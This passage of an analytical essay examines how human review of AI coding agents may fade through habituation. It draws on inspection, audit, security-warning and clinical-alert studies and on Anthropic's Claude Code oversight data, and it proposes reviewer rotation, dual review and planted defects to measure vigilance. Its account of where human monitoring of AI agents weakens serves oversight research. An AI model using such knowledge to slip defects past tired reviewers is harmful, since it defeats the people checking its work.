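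De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the call workers did well partly because they had learned to make these decisions without the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing senior workers, who had screened at least 300 reports before the tool arrived, with junior workers, who had started afterwards. Among reports without a flag, senior workers were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its score was understated, and junior workers were 15 points more likely. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so earlier practice doesn't seem to explain much of the workers' performance.

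That comparison is between different people, so it can't show whether anyone came to rely more on the tool over time. But the fault lasted more than two years, and the county recorded which worker handled each report. An analyst could check whether the same workers corrected less for understated scores in their second year with the tool than in their first. If they did, and the fault affected similar families in both years, that would be evidence of growing over-reliance.

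## Reassigning reviewers to separate the observer from the observed

An organisation can also test a reviewer by having a newcomer take over reviewing the same agent's work. If approval rose because the agent improved, the newcomer should also find few faults. If approval rose because the old reviewer had stopped looking for faults, recorded faults should jump when the newcomer arrives, and perhaps fall again as the newcomer gets used to the work.

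In the earlier example, the maintainer approved 83 percent of pull requests in July and rejected 17 percent. Suppose a newcomer reviews as the maintainer did in January, catching 80 percent of defects and rejecting 10 percent of sound work. If the agent's defect rate has fallen to 10 percent, the newcomer will also reject 17 percent of pull requests. If the defect rate is still 30 percent and the maintainer has grown lax, the newcomer will reject 31 percent.

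### Restaurant inspections in Florida

Government inspectors change often enough that this pattern can be seen on a large scale. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants in Florida, using state records from July 2003 to March 2010. The 358 inspectors checked 55 items, from food temperatures to fire extinguishers. In 27 percent of the inspections, the inspector was new to the restaurant.

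Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27 percent more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. The count rose when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit and then changed little until the next new inspector. After adjusting for differences between restaurants, inspectors and months, Jin and Lee estimated that an inspector reported 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, or about 18 percent of the average. The drop between the second and third visits was 0.013.

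Habituation usually builds up over many repetitions, so it doesn't easily explain a drop that is almost complete after one visit. An inspector who learns a kitchen's weak points and then mainly checks those would produce this pattern. A restaurant that repairs whatever the inspector cites would also produce it, but lasting repairs should also lower the number of violations the next new inspector finds.

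### Fresh attention or different tastes

Restaurants with more violations at their last inspection were very slightly less likely to get a new inspector, so the agency probably wasn't sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. Inspectors mostly worked near their homes, and a new one often came because a colleague had retired or the agency had hired someone. Jin and Lee used these staff changes, which no single restaurant could influence, as a substitute for random assignment, and still found that new inspectors reported more violations.

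Differences in strictness were harder to rule out. Some inspectors reported many more violations than others, even after adjustment for the restaurants they visited. A restaurant that expects a particular inspector to return may also clean up what that inspector cares about and neglect the rest. A new inspector with other priorities would then find more violations without inspecting more carefully.

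Jin and Lee therefore estimated each inspector's strictness from that person's visits to all restaurants, separately for three categories of violation. They then added the difference in strictness between the current and previous inspectors to their model. If restaurants cater to the previous inspector's tastes, the new inspector's violation count should depend on this difference, whereas fresh attention should raise the count regardless of who inspected before.

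The difference in strictness between successive inspectors had little effect. A newcomer who was 65 percent stricter than the previous inspector found only 1.9 percent more critical violations than their own strictness would predict. Being new to the restaurant raised the number of violations found by 12.7 to 17.5 percent, depending on the category, compared with an inspector on a second visit. Jin and Lee conclude that fading attention explains about half to two thirds of the original 27 percent gap.

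Jin and Lee also analysed four common items separately, because broad categories can hide inspectors' tastes for particular items. New inspectors reported 3.8 to 16.7 percent more violations of each item. The increases for the two non-critical items were 3.8 and 9.0 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for non-critical violations as a whole, so tastes may matter more than Jin and Lee suggest.

Jin and Lee leave open whether good judgment or habit led inspectors to skip areas that had passed before. Nobody reinspected the kitchens to count what each inspector had missed.

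### Returning auditors at factories

A study of factory audits shows how to separate an improvement in the work from a change in the person checking it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that an auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Its teams looked for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. Teams reported about 6.2 violations instead of 6.5, or 4 percent fewer, if at least one member had audited the factory before.

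Violations also fell from one audit to the next, whether or not the auditor was returning. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. The decline is what you would expect if factories were fixing their faults, and it is much larger than the 0.3 violations associated with a returning auditor. Someone who saw only the falling counts couldn't have told how much of the decline came from factories fixing faults and how much from auditors returning.

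The effect of a returning auditor could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7 percent. It may be smaller than in Florida because a team counted as familiar with only one returning member. The company chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't matching lenient auditors with particular factories, but the assignments weren't random.

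General experience had a different effect from familiarity with one factory. Auditors who had worked for the company longer reported more violations, although each additional year added less than the one before. In Florida, however, inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18 to 27 percent more violations than others. An organisation studying its code reviewers should therefore record both how long they have reviewed code and how long they have overseen a particular agent.

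### When the newcomer is wrong

Florida's novices may have been more alert, or just fussier. Short and colleagues mention earlier research that found a "nit-picking attitude" among new inspectors, who cited every violation because they knew too little about an industry to judge which ones were dangerous. More experienced inspectors may let trivial violations pass. A new code reviewer might likewise reject changes because they don't understand them or want to seem strict.

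Suppose the agent's defect rate has fallen to 10 percent and the old maintainer still reviews carefully. A newcomer who catches 80 percent of defects but rejects 26 percent of sound work will reject about 31 of every 100 pull requests. If the agent hadn't improved and the old maintainer had become lax, a careful newcomer would reject the same number.

Grading the rejected work shows whether the old maintainer had grown lax or the newcomer is fussy. In both cases, the newcomer rejects 14 more pull requests per hundred than the old maintainer did. If the maintainer had grown lax, 10 or 11 of the extra 14 are defective, and if the newcomer is fussy, all 14 are sound.

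Newcomers can also miss things because they don't know the code. If the agent hasn't improved but the newcomer, like the lax maintainer, catches only 45 percent of defects and rejects 5 percent of sound work, rejections won't rise. The organisation would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

### What happens when audit partners change

Regulators have faced the same trade-off in financial auditing. Many countries make companies periodically change their audit partner (the accountant who leads the audit) or their whole audit firm. Supporters hope a newcomer will notice what the predecessor overlooked, but opponents worry that the newcomer will miss errors while learning the client's business.

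*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies. Rotation was beneficial in 43, harmful in 41, neutral in 33 and mixed in 11. Most of the studies were about changing the whole audit firm. Those on how changing the partner affects audit quality were almost equally divided between favourable results and negative or neutral ones.

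American audit partners must hand over a client after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence in data from 2008 to 2014 that audit quality declined over a partner's tenure, and little evidence that a new partner improved it. Audit hours rose after a change of partner and then fell again. This resembles the cycle in Florida, but the extra hours may have gone into learning about the client, which wouldn't necessarily uncover more errors.

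CPA Practice Advisor (2020) notes one exception in the same study. Companies announced more restatements, or corrections of past accounts, in the first two years after a change of partner. New partners may have found errors their predecessors had passed. A second American study described by CPA Practice Advisor found some evidence of lower audit quality under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client. In contrast, *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) cites Italian research in which changing the partner improved audit quality but changing the firm did not.

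These studies mostly measure quality indirectly, such as by the accounting estimates in a company's reports, so they could miss a modest change in how many errors auditors catch. Even so, they suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume a new reviewer will be better than the previous one.

Florio also points out that many studies never observed a forced change of audit firm. They compared companies whose auditors had served for different lengths of time, and those in the United States found better audits where auditors had served longer. This implied that forcing a change would harm audits, but the few experiments that simulated a change didn't find that harm. Comparing long-serving code reviewers with new ones could mislead in the same way.

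### Separating skill from strictness

Randomly assigning work can show whether reviewers differ in skill or only in strictness. If each pull request goes to a randomly chosen reviewer, every reviewer gets about the same proportion of defective work. A reviewer who is only stricter than a colleague will reject more and let fewer defects through, so one who rejects more but also lets more defects through must be worse at telling good work from bad.

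Suppose three people review work with a 30 percent defect rate:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Rejections per hundred | Escaped defects per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maintainer | 80% | 10% | 31 | 6 |
| Equally skilled but more lenient | 68% | 5% | 24 | 9.6 |
| Less skilled | 60% | 30% | 39 | 12 |

In a 2022 study, the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu applied this reasoning to radiologists in the American veterans' health system, where chest X-rays were assigned almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which can't happen if radiologists differ only in strictness. Differences in skill could explain 39 percent of the variation in their decisions. The less skilled radiologists seemed to diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

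A careful newcomer may reject more work because they don't know the code well enough to tell good work from defective work reliably. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's work is defective and an escaped defect is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. At the best threshold, an experienced maintainer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.1 should reject 23 percent of the work, and 1.3 percent of all items will be escaped defects. A newcomer with a d′ of 1 should reject 38 percent but will still let through twice as many defects. Rejections would jump after the handover even though the old maintainer was the better reviewer and was using the right threshold.

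### A rotation design for AI agents

An organisation could pair experienced reviewers who oversee different agents on similar code, then have each pair swap agents. If one reviewer is stricter, rejections will rise for one agent and fall for the other, so averaging the two changes roughly cancels out the difference in strictness. In Florida, differences in strictness were far larger than the effect of being new, so a single handover reveals little. Jin and Lee estimated that reported critical violations would triple if every inspector were as strict as the strictest one, but would rise by only 18 percent if the agency assigned inspectors at random.

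Swaps should happen at random times. If managers replace reviewers after a serious bug, the newcomers will arrive when the agent is doing unusually badly. The reviewers also shouldn't know the date in advance. Some researchers expect departing auditors to work harder because a successor will examine their work, but a study in Florio's review found that partners put less effort into planning and testing before they left. Gipper and colleagues found that firms prepare for a handover by having the next partner shadow the current one, so the newcomer already has some exposure to the client.

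Random swaps also help separate the effects of tenure and calendar date, because a swap resets the reviewer's tenure with an agent to zero without resetting the date. If each reviewer goes through several swaps, an analyst can estimate both effects.

Reassigning reviewers to a different agent reveals habituation only if the habituation is specific to one agent. Someone who has learned to approve any change that passes its tests may do the same with the next agent, so rejections wouldn't rise sharply even if every reviewer had habituated. Some of the swaps should therefore bring in experienced people who have reviewed only human-written code.

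#### Two reviewers on the same work

For a month before and after each swap, the organisation can send a random sample of pull requests to both the old and the new reviewer. Neither should see the other's verdict or know which pull requests have a second reviewer, or they may rely on each other. A third person then grades the rejected pull requests without knowing who rejected them.

Defects that one reviewer finds can then serve as a test of the other. Suppose both review the same 1,000 pull requests. The newcomer finds 240 defects, the old maintainer finds 135, and 108 of these are the same. The old maintainer caught 108 of the newcomer's 240, which suggests a catch rate of 45 percent. The newcomer caught 108 of the maintainer's 135, or 80 percent. The estimated total is

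240 × 135 / 108 = 300 defects

The agent's defect rate is therefore about 30 percent. This calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of catching a defect doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. If both catch the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones, the calculation will overestimate their catch rates and underestimate the number of defects. Grading some of the items that both approved would help correct these errors.

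Projects with two regular reviewers could replace them one at a time, so that someone who knows the code always remains. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025), a study of audits that two partners sign, found partial support for the idea that staggered changes help.

#### Plotting the weeks around a swap

An analyst can combine the results by lining up all the swaps so that week zero is each newcomer's first week. An event-time plot then shows the average number of rejections in the weeks before and after, adjusted for changes over the same weeks in projects without a swap. The plot should also show how many rejected items were defective, because the same jump in rejections could have several explanations. The figures below cover the month before a swap, the month after it and a later month.

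| Explanation | Rejections per hundred | Defective items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent improved, everyone reviews as in January | 17, 17, 17 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Agent no better, reviewers grow lax with time | 17, 31, 17 | 13.5, 24, 13.5 |
| Agent improved, newcomer is fussy at first | 17, 31, 17 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Agent improved, newcomer correctly relaxes | 8, 17, 8 | 5.9, 8, 5.9 |

In the last row, the old reviewer has learned that the agent's defect rate is only 10 percent and uses the best threshold for it at the original costs. The newcomer first expects 30 percent and relaxes after learning the true rate. The later catch rate of 59 percent is the best one for this agent, even though the rise and fall in the catch rate look like lost vigilance. The organisation could reduce the confusion by telling newcomers the defect rate from a graded sample when they start.

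The newcomer should have the same workload as the old reviewer. Florida's inspectors reported about 4 percent fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day, so someone who starts with an empty queue may seem more vigilant just because they have more time.

Reliably detecting a jump in rejections from 17 to 31 percent takes about 145 pull requests before the swaps and 145 after. If each newcomer reviews twelve in the first month, that is about a dozen handovers. A relative increase of 17.5 percent, the largest of Jin and Lee's adjusted estimates, would raise rejections only from 17 to 20 percent. Detecting it would take about 2,600 pull requests both before and after, or roughly 220 handovers. An effect as small as the one in the supplier audits would take nearly 50,000 both before and after.

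## Signs of habituation in how people review

Software that handles permission prompts and code reviews usually logs when each item appeared, how long the overseer took and what they decided. These logs can show whether scrutiny fades and returns as a habituated response does, though not whether an approval was right. Rankin and others revised the recognised list of signs of habituation in 2009. Several of these signs would be strange in someone who had only learned that an agent does good work.

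### What habituation and learning predict

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes some signs of habituation. A habituated response recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while. It fades faster after several rounds of repetition and recovery, and when the repetitions come closer together. *Learning in Plants* adds that the response returns after a strong new stimulus.

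Unlike habituation, knowledge about an agent should not weaken after a break or a change in the prompt's appearance. A developer who has learned that only 1 command in 500 is harmful still knows this after a two-week holiday, and a new prompt colour gives them no reason to change their mind.

| Comparison | If overseers have habituated | If they have learned that the agent is reliable |
|---|---|---|
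| Before and after a holiday | Scrutiny recovers, then fades again | Scrutiny stays about the same |
| One holiday and the next | Scrutiny fades faster after each | Scrutiny has little left to lose |
| Old and redesigned prompts with the same content | Scrutiny is higher with the new design | Scrutiny is the same with both |
| Items close together and far apart | Scrutiny fades faster when they are close together | Only the number of informative cases matters |

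The best measure of scrutiny for these comparisons is the share of deliberately planted defects that reviewers catch. Rejections and reading time are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

The shape of the decline in scrutiny is much less useful, because habituation and learning both reduce scrutiny quickly at first and then level off. The maintainer who initially expects 10 percent of pull requests to be defective lowers that estimate to 6.7 percent after ten sound ones. After a hundred sound ones, ten more lower it only from 1.7 to 1.5 percent.

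### Holidays, redesigns and busy weeks

A break also lets people rest, so a developer may review more carefully afterwards only because they are less tired. Comparing breaks of different lengths can help separate fatigue from habituation. A developer should be about equally rested after a weekend and after two weeks away, but scrutiny lost to habituation should recover more after the two weeks.

Other things change during a holiday too. The vendor may have updated the agent, which gives even a well-calibrated developer a reason to check more. The developer may need longer to read code they have half forgotten, or may hurry through a backlog. An organisation can avoid some of these problems by using only breaks when the agent wasn't updated and colleagues kept the queue short. It would also need about 5,300 prompts on each side of the break to reliably detect a rise in rejections from 3 to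 4 percent. It could get these by taking the last 20 prompts before the break and the first 20 after it from about 265 developers.

A redesigned prompt is easier to study because the organisation can give it to a random half of its developers. If the new design works by being unfamiliar, its advantage should shrink as people get used to it, whereas the advantage of a clearer design should last. The redesign has to be unrelated to the agent's quality, because a developer who reads more carefully after the agent deletes the wrong file may be responding to evidence about the agent.

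Moving a developer to another project is a poor test for a similar reason. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed, so someone who had stopped reading prompts might start reading them again in a new project. But a calibrated developer would also be more careful there, because the agent's record on the old code is weaker evidence about the new code.

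According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, habituation develops faster but doesn't last as long when the intervals between stimuli are shorter. A developer who answers a hundred prompts in an afternoon might therefore stop reading them within the hour and be reading them again by morning, while a maintainer who reviews three pull requests a week would habituate more slowly but for longer. To test this, an organisation could randomly assign some maintainers twelve pull requests in one week of each month and others three every week. The first group would need extra time in the busy week, or they would check less because they were rushed.

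These signs come from research on simple responses, including those of plants and insects. Clicking through a prompt is fairly similar to these. But reading a pull request for ten minutes involves many separate judgements, and nobody has shown that they fade and recover together.

### Security warnings over five days

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested several of these predictions on computer users. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. They looked at 40 security warnings, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each one was. Every warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed with each appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling.

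An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average number fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Visual areas of the brain also responded less as warnings repeated. The researchers compared these responses with those to new pictures, so general tiredness doesn't explain the decline.

Attention partly recovered overnight. Judging by the fitted trends, people lost about 0.8 fixations per warning over a day's four showings and regained about 0.4 by the next morning. A developer could therefore seem to recover every morning and still be far less attentive by the end of a month. When the appearance of the warnings varied, fixations fell about a third more slowly within a session.

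Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people can look less at a warning without making worse decisions. Someone who has rated the same warning several times can rate it again from memory. The second experiment therefore measured what people did.

### Three weeks of risky apps

In this field experiment, students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each app was downloaded, the store listed the permissions it requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The analysis included 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day.

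The share of risky apps that students refused fell from 87 to 55 percent among the 55 whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87 to 76 percent among the 47 whose warnings kept changing.

This is better evidence than most studies of AI oversight provide, because the researchers knew which items the students should refuse and followed the same people for weeks. About 37 percent of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the decline wasn't caused by risky apps being rare.

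The fall in refusals could still have been partly learning. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and refusing one meant finding another to install. They may have concluded, correctly, that ignoring the warnings was harmless. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience, yet the group with changing warnings went on refusing most of the risky apps. This explains the 21-point gap between the groups at the end well, but not the 11-point fall that occurred even with changing warnings. That fall could reflect learning, boredom or habituation that the new designs didn't prevent.

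Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app when they saw it after a break of at least a day. Their odds of refusing were about 2.2 times as high, which would raise a refusal rate of 60 percent to about 77 percent. But this estimate is uncertain and narrowly misses statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

An organisation could use the same experimental design on its overseers by randomly assigning them fixed or changing prompts and planting dangerous commands in both groups. Detecting a gap as large as the one among the students would take only about 80 planted commands per group. If catch rates fell equally in both groups, habituation to the prompt's appearance would be an unlikely cause of the decline.

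### Habits and other people's notifications

Someone can approve by reflex without having habituated. In the appendices to their study, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, an automatic sequence of actions that a cue triggers. A developer may notice every prompt and still press Enter before thinking about it. Moving the buttons around could interrupt that habit without making the prompt more noticeable. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people ignored risky warnings less often when the buttons changed position at random. The experimenters attributed the improvement to reduced habituation, but breaking the habit would explain it just as well.

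A new overseer may also have habituated before seeing any prompts from the agent. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in *The Fog of Warnings*, study how habituation to ordinary notifications can transfer to security warnings that people confuse with them. A developer who has spent years dismissing pop-ups could start out inattentive and stay that way. Their approval rate would then be high from the start and stay flat, and redesigning the agent's prompts might not restore their attention if the prompts still looked like pop-ups.

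### Overload and desensitisation in clinics

Doctors' computer systems often warn them about dangerous drug combinations or remind them of overdue tests, and doctors override most of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this. One was overload, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect through repeated exposure.

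One study analysed almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between January 2010 and June 2013. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30 percent less for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference to acceptance.

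Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking whether acceptance of six newly introduced reminders peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, but many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. The researchers concluded that the data supported overload and not desensitisation.

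The case against desensitisation is fairly weak. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so another in the same format was hardly new to them. If they had already habituated to reminders in general, their response to the new ones would not have started high and then declined. The analysis also used monthly averages, which would hide a decline over the first few days.

The result for repeated reminders is also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a sign that a reminder was uninformative, but habituation also requires repetition. Overrides may also cause repeats, because a reminder that a clinician ignores can come back at the patient's next visit. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52 percent when they had accepted it.

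Ancker and colleagues cite another clinical study, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. Overload and habituation would each produce this difference, and the nurses were assessing their own vigilance.

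For AI agents, an analyst could separate overload from habituation by comparing the number of prompts in the current session with the total that a developer has ever seen. Overload depends mainly on the number in the session, while lasting habituation depends mainly on the total. Removing uninformative prompts should reduce overload, while changing how prompts look should reduce habituation.

The approval rate is a poor guide to whether removing prompts has worked. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts, and a hospital retires 50 of those 93. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 percent, even though they treat every remaining alert exactly as before.

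### Whether scrutiny vanished or moved

An overseer who stops checking one thing may have started checking another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this change among Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

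But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

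That is plausible, since watching the whole task may be a better use of someone's time than approving every command. However, the study compares people with different numbers of sessions, and they may differ in other ways. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day, and people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then. Anthropic also notes that everyone began with manual approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

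#### Why people interrupt

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often just because they now rarely stop it by rejecting permission prompts. Suppose new users interrupt in 5 of every 100 turns and reject a prompt in another 8, while experienced users interrupt in 9 and reject a prompt in another 2. Interruptions almost double, but total interventions fall from 13 to 11.

Greater use of automatic approval probably doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. That explanation assumes experience didn't change how people behaved under either setting. If both kinds of session also had the same number of turns, an increase in automatic approval from 20 to 40 percent of sessions would raise interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns only if people interrupted 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and 1 percent without it. A gap that large seems unlikely.

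Longer turns could explain much of the rest. If someone has a 5 percent chance of interrupting in any minute, they will interrupt 5 percent of one-minute turns but nearly 10 percent of two-minute turns. Anthropic reports a median turn of about 45 seconds for all users but doesn't separate new users from experienced ones. Harder tasks could have the same effect. People interrupt more on complex tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging work.

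Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 percent, the user had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed what they wanted. Anthropic doesn't break these shares down by user experience, so as users gained experience, corrections might have risen faster than other interruptions or not at all.

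The Decoder considered the increase less significant, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, because 9 percent is nearly twice 5 percent but still means that users don't interrupt 91 percent of turns. Whether 9 percent is too low depends on how many of the uninterrupted turns went wrong. An organisation could test this by planting a visible mistake in an automatically approved run and recording whether the user stops the agent.

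#### Longer runs and better results

Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked each turn before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused sharp jumps, so users were probably also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks while the product improved.

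The smooth growth in run length is only weak evidence that better models weren't the main cause, because people can be slow to respond to a sudden improvement. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day rolling average, which would make any jump look more gradual. Habituation builds up gradually too, so even if growing confidence caused the longer runs, smooth growth doesn't show that the confidence was warranted. The figure describes only the most extreme use, and it declined somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

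Anthropic's data on its own employees come closer to testing whether trust is warranted because they include a measure of quality. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Warranted trust should produce this pattern, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could miss the same subtle defects as a hurried employee. The employees may also have learned to give clearer instructions, which would improve the results and reduce the need to intervene.

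Data from other companies' agents are less reassuring. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and found that people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. You might expect the opposite if people were moving their attention to where it was most needed. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users. Some customers may also review the finished work in systems that Anthropic can't see. Both percentages are probably too high, though, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

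### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's production figures from August 2026 suggest that users' attention may also have moved to plans. Users rejected only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of plans, and Anthropic took this as a sign of reflexive clicking. Habituation would fit, because people see far more prompts than plans and frequent repetition speeds up habituation.

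The contrast also fits a developer who reviews commands and plans with equal vigilance. Suppose they catch 80 percent of the items they should stop and wrongly reject 1 percent of the others. They would reject 3 percent of commands if 2.5 percent were bad, and 39 percent of plans if 48 percent needed changing.

A developer who reads the plans but approves the commands without reading them may be dividing their attention sensibly. A plan can determine hundreds of later commands, so correcting it early could save hours. Reading each command may take more time than it saves if harmful commands are rare and easy to undo. But a sound plan can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong database.

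An organisation could check for selective attention by having someone independently grade a sample of commands for risk. The figures below assume 10,000 prompts, of which 250 are dangerous.

| | Rejections among 250 dangerous commands | Rejections among 9,750 safe commands | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reviewer | 200 | 98 | 3% |
| Reflexive reviewer | 8 | 292 | 3% |

Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have rejected 34 of the 250. That is much closer to the reflexive reviewer's total, although the testers had no files of their own to protect.

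Users may have come to approve a larger share of prompts over time. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. If that figure and the later one measure the same thing, rejections fell from 7 to 3 percent. The cause could be better commands, habituation, or a change in who was using the product.

Permission settings also make the comparison harder. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips the prompts, so the 3 percent figure leaves out many of the people who check least. Standing rules that allow harmless commands raise the rejection rate among the remaining prompts. But 43 percent of active command-line users had rules that let any program in a language such as Python run unchecked, which also removes some of the prompts most worth rejecting.

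### Reading time, comments and delays

Reading time misses a lot about attention, even though it seems like a more direct measure than the approval rate. In the brain-scanner experiment, every warning stayed on the screen for three seconds, but the time people spent fixating on it fell from 2.35 seconds on the first day to 2.08 on the fifth. A log of how long each warning was open would have shown no change.

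Logs provide better evidence that someone didn't read an item than that they did. If a developer approves a forty-line script half a second after it appears, they can't have read it in that time. If they take ten minutes, they may have studied it or been away from their desk. Even the half-second approval may be reasonable, because the developer may have watched the agent write the script a minute earlier.

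A quick response can also be deliberate. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update something unrelated. A developer may likewise understand a badly timed prompt and still dismiss it quickly.

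Reviewers also get faster with practice, because someone who knows a code base can find its weak points in less time, so speed is a poor measure of attention. The GitHub study showed that comment counts and delays before a review are poor measures too.

The distribution of reading times can be more informative than the average. Suppose a maintainer spent about ten minutes on every pull request in January and averages 5.5 minutes in July. They may now spend about 5.5 minutes on each one, perhaps because they have become faster or less thorough. Or they may spend ten minutes on 55 percent of them and a few seconds on the rest. In the second case, the organisation can check which pull requests the maintainer skips. The maintainer is probably being selective if these are mostly spelling corrections, but probably not if they include changes to the login system.

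Seeded defects can show whether reading time predicts how many defects a particular team catches. If reviewers catch 80 percent of seeds when they spend more than five minutes and 20 percent when they spend less than one, short reviews are a useful warning sign. The seeds should be similar in both cases, since people may spend less time on items that look simple. The organisation would have to repeat the check after the agent or the tasks change. It shouldn't set a target for reading time, because a reviewer can easily keep a pull request open for five minutes without reading it.

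## What happens to work after it is approved

A record of the problems that pull requests cause after a maintainer approves them can help test whether lighter checking is warranted. If it is, the defects that get past review should stay within what the stakes justify, whereas they should rise if the maintainer has become less vigilant than that.

In the earlier example, two explanations fit July's approval rate of 83 percent. About 2.4 percent of the approved pull requests would have a defect if the agent had improved, compared with about 20 percent if the maintainer had become laxer. Even a crude count of later bugs should reveal a difference that large.

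When differences are smaller, it matters whether the organisation measures escaped defects as a share of all reviewed items or only of approved ones. In the mixed case, where the agent improved and the maintainer became somewhat laxer, escaped defects rose from 6 to 7 percent of all reviewed items. But approvals rose too, so the share of approved items with a defect stayed at 8.7 percent, and an organisation that tracked only that share would see no change.

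A steady escape rate doesn't show that reviewers are checking enough, either. In Lijo's search model, a calibrated reviewer's escape rate stays the same as the agent improves, but its level depends on the costs and was 0.85 percent in the example. Under those costs, a team with a steady rate of 7 percent has been checking too little all along.

The outcome of a single decision is also weak evidence of whether the decision was good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome differs from a good decision because outcomes usually depend partly on luck. Someone who approves everything unread from an agent with a 2 percent defect rate will be right 98 times out of 100.

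### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

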